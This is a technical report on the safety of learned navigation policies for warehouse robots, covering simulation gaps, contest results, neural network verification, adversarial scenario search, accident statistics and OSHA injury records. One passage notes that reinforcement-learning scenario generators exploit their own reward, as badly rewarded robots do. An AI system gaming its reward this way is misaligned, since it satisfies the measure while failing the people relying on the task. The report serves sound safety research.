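Floor grip limits how hard a robot can brake, however strong its brakes are. Braking at 1.5 m/s² requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.15 if all the wheels brake, and about twice that if the braked wheels carry only half the weight. A patch of loose film or spilled liquid with a coefficient of 0.1 limits braking to about 1 m/s², the same as the dusty floor in the stopping-distance example. The organisers of the BARN Challenge, a yearly contest for robots on cluttered courses, list wheel friction among the causes of the sim-to-real gap, along with motor differences and sensor noise. A wheel that skids under braking turns less than it should for the distance the robot travels, which causes errors in any position estimate based on wheel rotation.

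A position error matters little for obstacles that the robot can detect directly, such as racks, but it matters for waypoints and restricted zones, which exist only on the map. An error of 2 degrees in the estimated heading shifts a waypoint or the edge of a restricted zone sideways by 35 cm at a distance of 10 m. The noise in NavRL++ training includes errors in the robot's own position and speed.

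### Which parts of NavRL++ helped

Xu and colleagues tested four versions of their policy with all the faults switched on. The results are averages over three levels of crowding, with 10,000 trials for each crowding level and floor type. The last column shows how sharply the robot kept changing speed.

| Version | Success, fixed obstacles only | Success, with moving obstacles | Speed changes (m/s²) |
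|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, clean training | 99.3% | 86.4% | 0.093 |
| No memory, training with faults | 68.8% | 85.8% | 0.081 |
| Two-second memory, clean training | 99.7% | 81.3% | 0.043 |
| Two-second memory, training with faults | 99.9% | 88.3% | 0.048 |

Adding memory alone made the robot drive much more smoothly but lowered its success rate among moving obstacles by five points. Training with faults then raised the success rate by seven points. The full method therefore beats the simplest version by only about two points among moving obstacles, and its clearest benefit is that the robot jerks about half as much.

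Most of the progress came from better basic training. The team's earlier policy, NavRL, succeeded in 63.1% of these tests. Giving every episode a random goal, simulating more robots and gradually increasing the difficulty raised this to 92.9%, before the team added memory or faults. A team with a fragile policy should probably fix its basic training before it simulates dozens of faults.

The results in the table come from simulation. Xu and colleagues tested the policy in a second simulator with different physics, where it succeeded in 99% to 100% of trials with fixed obstacles and 81% to 94% with moving ones. They also ran it without retraining on a physical drone and a four-legged robot, but judged its performance only qualitatively, so the gap between simulated and physical performance remains unmeasured.

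### Learned and classical entries in the BARN Challenge

In the BARN Challenge, teams can enter any controller they like, but all use the same small wheeled robot, which has a 2D lidar and a top speed of 2 m/s. Teams qualify on 50 unseen simulated courses. The finalists' robots then drive through three courses of cardboard boxes with a few centimetres of clearance. The best three of five timed runs on each course count, for a total score out of nine.

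| Year | Winner | Method | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | UT AMRL | Classical | 8 of 9 |
| 2023 | KUL+FM | Classical | 9 of 9 |
| 2024 | LiCS-KI | Imitation learning | 6 of 9 |
| 2025 | RRSL | Classical | 7 of 9 |
| 2026 | IN2BOT | Classical | 7 of 9 |

The organisers have made the courses harder, so the scores are not evidence of a decline. No policy trained by reinforcement learning has won. The only learned winner, in 2024, was a network trained to imitate the 2023 winner's classical controller. According to the 2024 report, it finished all ten runs on the first two courses and failed all five on the third. Its team had added a classical safety check for the physical robot.

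LiCS-KI returned in 2025 with reinforcement learning, which the team hoped would transfer better to the physical robot, but illness kept the team out of the finals. All four finalists in both 2025 and 2026 used classical methods. The 2026 report attributes this to the precision the courses require and to engineers being able to inspect and adjust a classical controller on the spot.

The sim-to-real gap affects classical controllers too. In the 2025 report, RRSL, the eventual winner, ranked seventh of nine teams in simulation, while the team in second place completed three of nine physical runs. In 2026, a team that had scored 0.4814 out of a possible 0.5 in simulation completed no physical runs. IN2BOT won both stages that year with a route planner, a local planner that chooses among the open gaps in the lidar scan, hand-written speed rules, and a layer that blocks forward motion when an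 obstacle is too close. It was the slowest of the three teams that finished any physical runs, taking about five times as long as a human driver with a remote control.

Nearly all of these results depend on people adjusting the software at the course. Since 2025, teams have had to try most courses once before making any adjustments. In 2026, only one of these twelve first attempts succeeded, and the teams then had 20 to 25 minutes for tuning and timed runs. A network that trains as quickly as FlashNav's could in principle be retrained in that time. Warehouse aisles are much wider than the gaps in the contest, but a warehouse floor changes several times a day with no engineer present to adjust the software.

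The rankings are imprecise, since two extra successes in nine runs can easily be luck. In 2026, radio interference from a neighbouring robot race also kept the runner-up, EW-Glab, from connecting to its robot for most of its session on the third course. EW-Glab completed no runs there, while IN2BOT, which had no interference, completed three.

The contest has also moved away from testing moving obstacles, the hazard that matters most in a warehouse. In 2025 the organisers placed six to ten small robots, moving at up to 0.5 m/s, at the end of each course, but most entrants failed before reaching them. The organisers left moving obstacles out of the 2026 finals and plan to use only static courses for the foreseeable future. Team Robo, the only finalist that designed its controller for moving obstacles, scored 0.1236 on the simulated courses that contain them and 0.4515 on the static ones.

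## Formal verification and deliberate search for failures

A simulated or physical trial covers only the situations that occur in it. Formal verification treats the trained network as a mathematical function and can determine what it will command for every sensor reading in a chosen range, including readings no one thought to test.

### What a verifier takes and returns

A neural network verifier takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a forbidden output. It returns either an input from the set that produces the forbidden output, called a counterexample, or a proof that no such input exists. For a warehouse robot, the set might contain every scan with an obstacle less than half a metre ahead, and the forbidden output might be any forward speed above walking pace.

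A toy network shows how software can check infinitely many inputs. Its only input is the distance to the goal, g, between 0 and 1 m, and it scores two actions:

forward = max(0, g − 0.3)

turn = 0.1 + max(0, g − 0.1)

The robot takes the action with the higher score, and an engineer wants to prove that it always turns. Across the whole input range, the forward score lies between 0 and 0.7 and the turn score between 0.1 and 1. These intervals overlap, so the bounds don't prove that the turn score is always higher. The verifier then splits the input range into pieces and computes the bounds again for each one.

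| Distance to goal | Highest forward score | Lowest turn score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 m | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 m | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 m | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 to 1 m | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Turning wins in every piece, and the pieces cover the whole range, so the proof is complete.

The computation required rises steeply with the number of inputs. Dividing each input's range into quarters gives four pieces for one input, 262,144 for nine, and about 5 × 10⁸⁶ for the 144 range beams of the NavRL++ policy. Practical tools divide the ranges only where the bounds are too loose. Many also split on the network's rectified linear units (ReLUs), the max(0, …) steps in its formulas. Each ReLU is either off or on, and once every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear formula. A network with 32 ReLUs has up to 4.3 billion such combinations. Verifiers rule out most of them in groups, but no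 known method is fast in the worst case.

### 780 policies with good training records

Amir and colleagues ran a verifier called Marabou on their 780 TurtleBot policies, each of which had succeeded in at least 96% of training episodes. Every network had nine inputs, seven of them range readings, two layers of 16 ReLUs, and one output for each of the robot's three moves. That makes 483 adjustable numbers. The researchers checked six properties:

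- **Three collision properties.** An obstacle is less than 18.5 cm away, either straight ahead or 30 degrees to the left or right. Every other beam reads at least 20 cm, so the robot has room to turn. The forbidden output is moving forward, which would cause a collision within two steps.
- **Alternating loop.** The robot turns right and then left, which returns it to the heading it started from.
- **Two full circles.** The robot makes twelve 30-degree turns in the same direction.

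A robot without memory that returns to the same position and heading repeats the loop until something on the floor changes, as in the dead-end example.

Checking a loop means running the network several times within one query, and the successive scans must be consistent, so that an obstacle in one does not vanish from the next. Amir and colleagues solved this by spacing the beams 30 degrees apart, the same angle as the robot's turn. After a turn, six of the seven readings are the previous ones shifted by one place, and only the seventh is new.

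The table shows how many of the 260 policies from each training algorithm broke the properties. The last column leaves out queries that the verifier could not finish.

| Algorithm | Possible collision | Alternating loop | Full-circle queries with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 260 | 260 | 44.8% |
| Reinforce | 256 | 145 | 30.7% |
| PPO | 236 | 214 | 12.4% |

Of the 780 policies, 752 could drive into an obstacle that they had room to avoid, and 778 broke at least one of the six properties. The two that passed were both trained with PPO. Amir and colleagues then ran flagged policies on a physical TurtleBot and reproduced the bad behaviour, confirming that the counterexamples can correspond to real failures. However, they published the robot tests as a video demonstration, without failure rates.

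The count of 752 is conservative because Marabou reported a collision only if the forward score exceeded the other scores by a margin larger than about three quarters of the winning margins in ordinary driving. The two surviving policies may therefore still choose to move forward in a forbidden situation, but by a narrower margin.

The two survivors also drive differently. One will move forward when an obstacle is a little over 0.42 m ahead. The other never moves forward when an obstacle is closer than 0.88 m, so it would struggle to reach a goal beside a rack.

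### Good behaviour lost in further training

For each algorithm, Amir and colleagues trained from 52 random seeds and kept five versions of the network per seed, each with more training than the last. They found 21 cases with DDQN, 10 with Reinforce and one with PPO in which a version was free of full circles but a later one was not. All the versions had met the 96% success threshold, so a developer watching only the success rate would have missed the change. A proof therefore applies to one set of weights, and a team that continues training has to run the verifier again.

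The study also used gradient search, which takes less computation than verification. It starts from one input and repeatedly adjusts the input's values in the direction that most raises the score of the forbidden action. On the three collision properties, gradient search found 1,421 violations, while the verifier found 2,126. For PPO policies, it found only 345 of 600 violations.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to gradient search, because each search ran only once, for 40 steps from the centre of the input range. Restarting from many random points would probably have found more violations. But gradient search cannot prove that no violations exist, as a verifier can.

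### Readings that may never occur

Some of the verifier's counterexamples are sets of sensor readings that no possible floor could produce, because the collision properties let each beam take any value in its range regardless of the neighbouring readings. With seven beams 30 degrees apart, a few well-placed posts could produce almost any combination. With several hundred beams, neighbouring beams mostly hit the same surface, and a scan that jumps between 0.3 m and 8 m from one beam to the next is unlikely to come from a real aisle. The more detailed the sensor, the larger the share of counterexamples that will be unrealistic, unless an engineer also specifies what real scans look like.

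Networks with memory add another difficulty because their commands depend on a stored summary of the past as well as on the current scan, and a verifier may use a summary that no real drive could produce. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that existing tools cannot distinguish reachable memory states from unreachable ones. The memory layers that got Jestel and colleagues' robot out of dead ends therefore make its policy harder to verify.

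Some odd readings matter, because stretch film, glass and a dirty lens all produce scans that match no real arrangement of objects, and a robot is most likely to misjudge its surroundings when this happens. Other counterexamples are possible but rare, such as a goal 25 cm to the robot's side with a post directly in front. Verification gives the same weight to a situation that arises every minute and one that arises once in ten years.

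A counterexample can be a useful warning. Corsi and colleagues found counterexamples for their best five policies, which had completed 100 test runs without a collision. All five policies collided in further testing.

A proof covers only the stated property. A network that provably never drives forward when a beam reads less than 18.5 cm can still hit a pallet that overhangs above the beams. An engineer could also enforce a rule this simple with a safety filter, without changing the network. Verification is more useful for loops and excessive caution, which a filter does not fix.

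### Training on the violations

A yes-or-no verification result is of little use during training, when nearly every network violates nearly every property. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) instead measured the share of a property's input set that produces the forbidden action. Computing this share exactly took 157 seconds on average, too long to repeat throughout training, so they estimated it by running the network on 10,000 random inputs from the set, which took 0.06 seconds. The exact share averaged 76.5% and the estimate 76.2% across ten partly trained networks and three properties.

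They then subtracted this share from the reward whenever the robot got into a dangerous situation. An ordinary collision penalty applies to one state, but this penalty also covers similar situations the robot has not met yet. They tested the policies in an unfamiliar arena with fixed and moving obstacles, and recorded collisions without stopping the robot.

| Training | Goals reached | Collision score |
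|---|---|---|
| PPO without a penalty | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| PPO with a collision penalty | 6.4 | 25.5 |
| PPO with the violation penalty | 7.7 | 17.9 |
| Constrained PPO | 2.5 | 18.2 |

The violation penalty gave the best compromise, but the robot still hit obstacles often. The method also depends on someone writing the right properties. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023) presents CROP, a program that writes these properties automatically. After each collision, CROP records the action that caused it and the readings just before it, forbids that action for similar readings, and merges nearly identical rules.

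In the second study's unfamiliar arena, robots trained with CROP reached 8.8 goals with a collision score of 1.8. Those trained with hand-written properties reached 8.2 goals, but their collision score was 84.9, far worse than the 2.4 from a plain collision penalty. The same kind of hand-written penalty had been the safest in the earlier study. The second study's robot had 21 beams all round it, compared with 11 in the earlier study. It could also get stuck against obstacles, so a few stuck robots may account for much of the high collision score.

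Violations can also show where a shield is needed. Corsi and colleagues divided the input space into small regions and used random sampling to sort them into apparently safe and unsafe ones. Marabou then checked the apparently safe regions, which took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy on a computing cluster. The robot runs the shield only in regions without a proof, which was 29% to 45% of the time in their simple two-dimensional task. This made the controller 13 to 22 times slower than the network alone, compared with 31 to 40 times slower when the shield always ran.

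On the mapless navigation task, which is closer to a robot's real work, the shield was active 1% to 62% of the time, depending on the policy. The slowdown fell from about 4.5 times to 1.5–3.6 times. Corsi and colleagues skipped the Marabou step there to save time, so the "safe" regions are based on sampling and the guarantee is only probabilistic.

### Large networks with tiny questions

The Amir experiment was close to the limit of what the verifier could handle. Single-step queries usually finished in seconds and two-step ones in minutes, but the 12-step queries, which checked for circling, took hours. About 450 of these, or 29%, reached the 12-hour time limit, and no other queries did. At 15 commands a second, 12 steps is only 0.8 seconds of driving, a short time for a warehouse robot. The obstacles also stood still, and the robot only turned on the spot.

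Verifiers have improved a great deal since. An annual competition compares them on standard problems. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and eleven in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It computes bounds on a graphics card and splits the problem where they are too loose, much as in the toy example. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

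The networks in the competition range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but the questions about the largest ones are very narrow. One set of problems covers object recognition by indoor robots, with networks of up to 7.4 million parameters. The task is to check whether the answer stays the same when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre, whereas a warehouse team wants to know what happens when the robot is anywhere in the aisle.

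The problems that cover a controller's whole operating range use small networks. In one set, the verifier has to show that a learned safety condition holds in every state of a simulated system, taking into account how the system moves. Those networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. A policy that steers by camera, like the learned ones on the iw.hub, fits neither group because it has a large network and has to handle a wide range of situations.

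Over many steps, the verifier also has to model how the floor changes in response to the robot. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* calls checks of a single decision the most mature kind of verification. For longer drives, the verifier's estimate of where the robot might be grows at each step and soon becomes too broad to prove anything. According to *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), tools that follow a controller over time have assumed it takes only a few input numbers. Researchers working with cameras therefore substitute a simplified model of the images, and the proof depends on that model's accuracy. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) makes the policy easier to verify during training, but still lists navigation among many obstacles as a hard case.

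Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did this once, and the fourth-placed tool did it 94 times. Anyone who relies on a proof in a safety argument should therefore check the result with a second tool. The organisers want verifiers to eventually output proofs that other software can check.

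### Searching for the floor that breaks the robot

Engineers can also search a simulator for situations that the policy handles badly, without examining the network's internals. *SPHINX* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, defines the task as finding the scenario ξ that maximizes L(θ, ξ), a measure of how badly a policy with weights θ does in that scenario. Developers can then retrain the policy on the scenarios they find and search again.

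In a warehouse, ξ might specify where the pallets stand, when a worker steps out from behind a rack, and how fast the worker walks. The search program runs a scenario, records how close the robot came to the worker, changes the scenario slightly, and keeps the changes that bring the two closer together. Unlike a verifier, it can test any policy with any sensor over a whole trip among moving people.

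Without constraints, such a search soon finds collisions that no controller could avoid at the robot's speed. In the stopping-distance example, a robot travelling at 1.5 m/s must see a worker walking straight towards it from 3.2 m away to stop in time. If the search places the worker 2 m away, every controller travelling at that speed will collide. This may be a good reason to lower the speed limit at that corner, but it doesn't help evaluate the network.

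*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) identifies the central difficulty of the field as finding scenarios that cause failures while keeping them realistic. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) warns that searches driven by reinforcement learning tend to produce unrealistic behaviour, because the search exploits its own reward just as a robot with a badly designed reward does. One precaution is to keep only scenarios in which a planner with full information would have avoided the collision.

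Most of this work concerns road traffic. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) generates dangerous variations of recorded traffic and trains the driving policy against them. It reports that its generator exposes more weaknesses than competing ones, especially in policies that react to other vehicles. For robots, *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) compares several scenario generators by running a simulated robot 50 times in each scenario and counting timeouts, collisions and wrong turns. Researchers have also begun to apply such methods to warehouse-type robots, as in *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025).

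AI agents can now propose test scenarios. In *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026), one agent reads the program that controls a robot arm, looks for weak points, such as a position measured once and never updated, and changes the scene to exploit them. A navigation network has no readable program, so an agent would have to look for the network's weak points in the robot's behaviour. It could still read the code around the network, including the route planner and the rules for waypoints.

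### Three million hours without an accident

Neither method says how often a robot will have an accident, and a search that finds nothing doesn't show that the rate is low. The direct way to measure it is to drive and count. Suppose accidents happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in N hours is

e^(−λN)

If accidents occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of N hours without one is e^(−λN). An accident-free record would be surprising if this chance were below 5%, which happens when λN exceeds about 3.0. N hours without an accident therefore give a 95% upper bound on λ of about 3/N.

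To show a rate below one accident per million hours, a site needs three million accident-free hours. A fleet of 100 robots working 20 hours a day drives 730,000 hours a year, so the test takes about four years, and each accident lengthens it.

| Accidents during the test | Upper bound on the rate | Hours needed | Time for 100 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/N | 3.0 million | 4.1 years |
| 1 | 4.7/N | 4.7 million | 6.5 years |
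| 2 | 6.3/N | 6.3 million | 8.6 years |

A good fleet can easily fail the shortest version of this test. If its true rate is one accident per two million hours, half the allowed rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing three million hours without an accident. At one accident per ten million hours, the chance is 74%.

The calculation also assumes that nothing changes for four years. If the team retrains the network every three months, each version runs for about 182,500 hours, and a clean record shows only that its rate is below 16 per million hours. Some hours are also less informative than others. A hundred robots running the same network in the same hall share the same weaknesses, and a night shift with nobody on the floor provides little evidence about collisions with people.

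Simulation is far faster. At the pace of the NavRL++ training run, which gathered 80,000 hours of experience in 200 hours, one graphics card would simulate three million hours in about ten months, and thirty cards would need ten or eleven days. But the resulting bound on the accident rate would apply only to simulated workers, who don't do some things real workers do, such as carrying a long carton or turning back for a dropped box.

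Engineers can save most of that effort by simulating only the dangerous moments and correcting for how rare they are. Suppose a worker steps out at a blind corner in front of a robot on one mission in 1,000. The team simulates 10,000 such encounters and records 20 collisions, a rate of 0.2%. Multiplying the two rates gives two collisions per million missions from this cause. The team would have had to simulate about ten million ordinary missions to record the same 20 collisions.

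The estimate leaves out every kind of accident the team did not think to simulate, and its accuracy depends on the figure of one in 1,000. If workers step out five times as often, the collision rate is five times as high. A simulator cannot show how often workers step out, so somebody has to count encounters in the building.

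## Records from working warehouses

There are few public counts of how often people step out in front of robots in working warehouses, or how often the robots hit them. The accident reports that explain what happened mostly concern automated guided vehicles (AGVs), which follow set paths. Companies publish little about the software that steers their fleets.

### Where learning is in use

There is no clear public example of a warehouse where a policy trained by reinforcement learning routinely steers robots past people, though a company could be running such a policy without announcing it. Idealworks, the maker of the iw.hub, was still testing learned steering in October 2026, and its production vehicles navigate with the company's classical software. Abi Hana and colleagues write that industrial use depends on whether learned policies stay reliable on real robots in real facilities, and whether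 they can match the existing software on task success, efficiency, safety and onboard computing. In the team's own hall, the learned policies fell short of the classical software.

Learning is closer to daily use in coordinating whole fleets. Amazon trained the models in *DeepFleet* (2025) on production data from storage floors and sorting floors. On storage floors, robots carry shelving units to workstations, where people pick items from them. On sorting floors, each robot takes one package to a drop-off point and ejects it with a built-in conveyor belt. The models treat each floor as a network of locations and each move as a step from one location to the next. This is detailed enough to represent congestion but far too coarse for steering around a worker's foot. Training on production data also doesn't show that the models direct the robots they learned from.

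*Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* describes a neural network that sets the order in which a classical planner computes the robots' paths. The network has so far run only in a simulated warehouse.

A robot that works among people does not necessarily use learned steering, since a classical planner and a certified stop are enough for it to share a floor with them. In *Meet the growing army of Amazon robots working alongside humans*, Schwartz (2025) reports trying out Proteus, a mobile robot built to work alongside staff, at Amazon's robotics hub near Boston. Amazon's reported fleet of more than 750,000 mobile robots is not evidence of learned steering either. A patent shows only that a company has described a method, and a pilot may last a few weeks with the developer's engineers on the floor.

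### People struck and pinned

US employers must report to OSHA any work injury that leads to a hospital stay, an amputation or the loss of an eye. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, searched these reports for 2015 to 2022 and found 77 accidents with robots. Most involved fixed robots, but mobile robots caused 23 accidents with 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet.

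RecallCheck's *Amazon Fulfillment Center*, an online copy of an OSHA report, describes a later accident that fits this pattern. On the evening of 1 August 2024, a robotic drive unit struck an employee who was walking on the robotics floor of a Colorado Springs warehouse. It broke his left ankle, and he needed surgery.

*FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, describes how a driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a water bottling company in Washington State in 2015. The forklift had stopped and sounded an alarm because its sensors had detected an object. The coordinator apparently tried to pull a piece of torn plastic off the forks without first pressing the emergency stop. He was probably bending or kneeling under the raised forks, outside the area that the sensor covered. Once the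 plastic was gone, the forklift automatically resumed work, and the forks came down and crushed him. A better choice of path would not have prevented his death. The manufacturer's instructions required an emergency stop before anyone cleared an obstruction, to prevent this kind of accident.

The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV*, an entry in a public register of robot accidents, summarises the OSHA report on a 2019 case. A woman was labelling pallets beside an AGV. Someone had altered the software so that it treated a previously excluded area as free. The AGV set down a pallet of tiles there and pinned her against another pallet, dislocating and fracturing her hip. A co-worker pressed the emergency stop at the back of the vehicle, but it failed. A learned policy that takes its goals and restricted zones from a map would receive the same wrong instruction,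 though it might detect the person in time.

Several victims were tending the vehicles and not just walking past them:

- In 2012, staff at a Kraft warehouse in Illinois found a worker pinned between a laser-guided AGV and a rack. The dead worker's job was to oversee the AGVs, according to MHL News' *Death by AGV is a Tragic Surprise*. In MHL News' *Fate's Often our Cruelest Teacher* (2012), an OSHA spokesman calls it a type of event the agency had not had before.
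- In 2021, an AGV's forks broke the leg of an employee who was working on another AGV, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg*.
- Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, describe a worker who reached under an AGV for a safety switch. The wheel moved and ran over his hand.

Simulated people in navigation experiments walk from one place to another and never reach under a vehicle. A policy could do very well in these simulations without ever encountering the posture in which the Washington worker died.

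Loads and racks cause injuries too. In Texas in 2021, a pole on an AGV struck a worker in the chest, according to RecallCheck's *UPS* entry. A policy that treats the robot as a circle of fixed size doesn't account for a load that sticks out. In December 2020, a turret truck (a tall forklift for narrow aisles) hit the upright of a rack at only 5 mph (2.2 metres per second) while someone was switching it from manual to automated mode. Safety+Health's *OSHA's most interesting cases* reports that the rack collapsed and killed a worker 60 metres away. Most AMRs are lighter than a turret truck, so they are less likely to bring down a rack, but a training reward that gives every collision the same small penalty doesn't account for what the rack is holding up.

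### What the reports leave out

None of these records identifies a learned policy as the cause of an accident. That is weak evidence that learned policies are safe, because few warehouses seem to use them and the forms would rarely show that a robot was running one.

An OSHA severe injury report gives the injury, the body part, the type of event, the source and a short narrative. The Colorado Springs report lists the source as "Material handling and warehousing machinery n.e.c." (not elsewhere classified). Its narrative doesn't cover whether the robot had detected the man, whether it braked or what software it ran. OSHA's summary of severe injuries for 2022 and 2023 groups sources more broadly. Machinery accounts for 25% and vehicles for 16%, and a mobile robot could plausibly belong to either group. Schoonover and colleagues point out that no standard code exists for robot injuries.

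Keyword searches of the narratives can miss relevant accidents and return irrelevant ones. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "Robot" list 20 accidents between January 2019 and February 2024, most involving fixed arms and other factory machines. The only one in general warehousing is from January 2020, when a "robot pusher" repeatedly struck an employee's feet. The list omits the woman pinned by the tile pallet and the worker with the broken leg, although both accidents fall within those dates. A search for "AGV" can also return accidents involving vehicles with drivers. In RecallCheck's *JOHN DEERE COMPANY* entry, employees were driving the "AGVs" involved in a 2018 accident.

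Suresh and colleagues put far more work into the search. They searched Ohio's workers' compensation claims from 2001 to 2020 with a long list of keywords, including misspellings such as "robto". Three people read each of the 2,399 candidates, and they kept 1,076 claims. Of these, 64 involved mobile robots, 937 involved fixed robots, and 75 could not be classified. The claim narratives are one to three sentences long. In a third of the claims, the reviewers couldn't tell whether the robot had power at the time, so they had little hope of learning what software was steering it.

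The Ohio figures also undercount warehouse accidents. Only four of the 1,076 claims came from transportation, warehousing and utilities, but the data leave out most very large employers, which insure themselves. Some workers don't file claims because they fear retaliation or don't understand the system. The yearly number of claims fell by 51% over the period, which Suresh and colleagues think may partly reflect better safety standards. They could not calculate injury rates because they had no reliable employee counts. Nobody recorded the hours people spent near robots either.

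Some have suggested that reports include the robot's model number. For a learned policy, this would not be enough, because a company can retrain the network without changing the model number. An investigator would also need the network version, the sensor readings and commands from the last seconds, and a log of whether the certified stop triggered. They could then replay the readings through the network to check whether the policy drove at the worker, and through a classical planner to see whether it would have braked sooner. Without such a comparison, even if it were clear that the robot hit the worker, an investigator couldn't tell whether the cause was a bad policy, worn brakes, or a corner that no controller could take safely at that speed.

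Some harm would not appear in a robot database. If a worker twists a knee jumping away from a swerving robot, the injury form may record a sprain or a fall with no reference to the robot.

### Fewer severe injuries and more strains

Injury rates for whole buildings avoid the problem of classifying individual accidents. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) compared yearly injury records from robotic and traditional sites among 141 Amazon fulfilment centres between 2016 and 2020. Robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries, defined as those that made the worker miss days of work, and 77% more non-severe ones.

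The effect on total injuries depends on the starting mix of severe and non-severe injuries. For a traditional site with five of each, applying the percentages gives 3 severe and 8.9 non-severe injuries, a 19% rise in the total. The total falls only if more than about 66% of injuries were severe at the start.

The extra injuries at robotic sites seem to come from something other than collisions. Burtch and colleagues attribute them at least partly to faster work. To test this, they compared changes in sprains and strains with changes in injuries such as cuts and fractures during peak periods like Prime Day and Black Friday. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sprains rise in peak weeks from 10 to 16 at robotic sites and from 10 to 13 at traditional sites, while other injuries rise from 10 to 12 at both. Sprains have then risen by 4 more than other injuries at robotic sites and by 1 more at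 traditional sites, a difference of 3. Inexperienced seasonal staff might raise every kind of injury, and busy weeks might raise sprains everywhere, but neither would produce that difference. Burtch and colleagues found a relative increase in sprains and strains at robotic sites in peak periods.

The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers, which fit this explanation. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) reports that people at robotic sites described the work as less exhausting but said their pick targets were sometimes two to three times higher. Workers there repeat the same reach and grasp more often while the robots do the walking.

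The evidence linking pace to strain is fairly good, but the study can't fully isolate the robots' effect. Amazon did not choose at random which sites would get robots, and robotic buildings may differ in age, size and stock. The study also compares buildings with and without robots, not different ways of steering them. A learned policy that moved goods faster than a classical planner could add to strain injuries even if its robots never hit anyone.

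Other counts disagree about which sites are safer:

| Source of the figures | Year | Robotic sites compared with other Amazon sites |
|---|---|---|
| Burtch and colleagues | 2016–2020 | Severe injuries 40% lower, non-severe 77% higher |
| Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions | 2019 | Serious injuries more than 54% higher |
| Amazon | 2022 | All recordable incidents 15% lower, lost-time incidents 18% lower |

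OnLabor, a blog on labour law, reports the union coalition's figure, which works out at 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites and about 5.1 elsewhere. Amazon has published its own comparison. Different definitions of a serious injury may explain part of the conflict among the sources. Burtch and colleagues class a sprain that puts someone on light duty as non-severe. If light-duty cases were counted as serious, many of the extra strains would be too. The data also cover different years, and neither Amazon's percentages nor the coalition's adjust for differences between buildings.

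Amazon and its critics also dispute the underlying records. The Senate HELP Committee, which covers health and labour, published internal Amazon data showing more than 10 recordable injuries per 100 workers during Prime Day 2019. An investigation by the news organisation Reveal, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, used leaked company records and found that injuries were especially frequent at robotic sites and in peak weeks. Amazon had maintained that recordable incidents do not rise at peak. According to Fortune (2024), the company denies under-reporting, and a spokesperson said that OSHA had found no intentional or systemic errors in a review of nearly six months. None of these figures separates collisions with robots from other injuries.

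### Accident-free kilometres

Vendors' safety claims often concern something other than collisions. In Automated Warehouse's *Warehouse safety can improve with automation, says Locus Robotics*, a marketing executive at Locus, which makes autonomous mobile robots, cites a company study in France of how the robots complied with European labour and ergonomics rules. Robots that spare workers long walks may well improve ergonomics, but this doesn't show how they behave at a blind corner.

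A claim of accident-free distance would be more relevant, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. At an average of 1 metre per second, a million kilometres is about 278,000 hours of driving, which a fleet of 100 robots running 20 hours a day would complete in less than five months. By the rule for accident-free records, covering that distance without an accident shows only that the true rate is probably below 11 accidents per million hours. At 2 metres per second, the same distance would take half as many hours and so be weaker evidence about the hourly rate.

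A claim of accident-free distance also needs a definition of "accident". A vendor that counts only injuries requiring a hospital stay will report far fewer accidents than one that counts every contact with a rack. As with accident-free hours, kilometres driven on an empty floor or before the last retraining are weak evidence of safety. A buyer can ask instead for the number of safety stops per hour in shared aisles.

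Even an accurate clean safety record may be due more to the robot's certified stop than to its learned policy, because the two act together, as they did in the iw.hub trials. In *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (EHS Today, 2026), Michael Bearman argues against relying on AI navigation for safety at all.

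## Safety standards, the certified stop and the safety case

Safety standards for driverless vehicles already follow much of Bearman's advice in EHS Today. They set reliability grades for the functions that detect people and stop the vehicle, but not for the software that chooses the route. A manufacturer can therefore sell an AMR with uncertified navigation software.

Developers of learned navigation sometimes argue that nobody needs to trust the policy because the certified stop prevents harm. Whether that is true depends on what the stop has to do and on what can still go wrong when it works as designed.

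### What ISO 3691-4 requires

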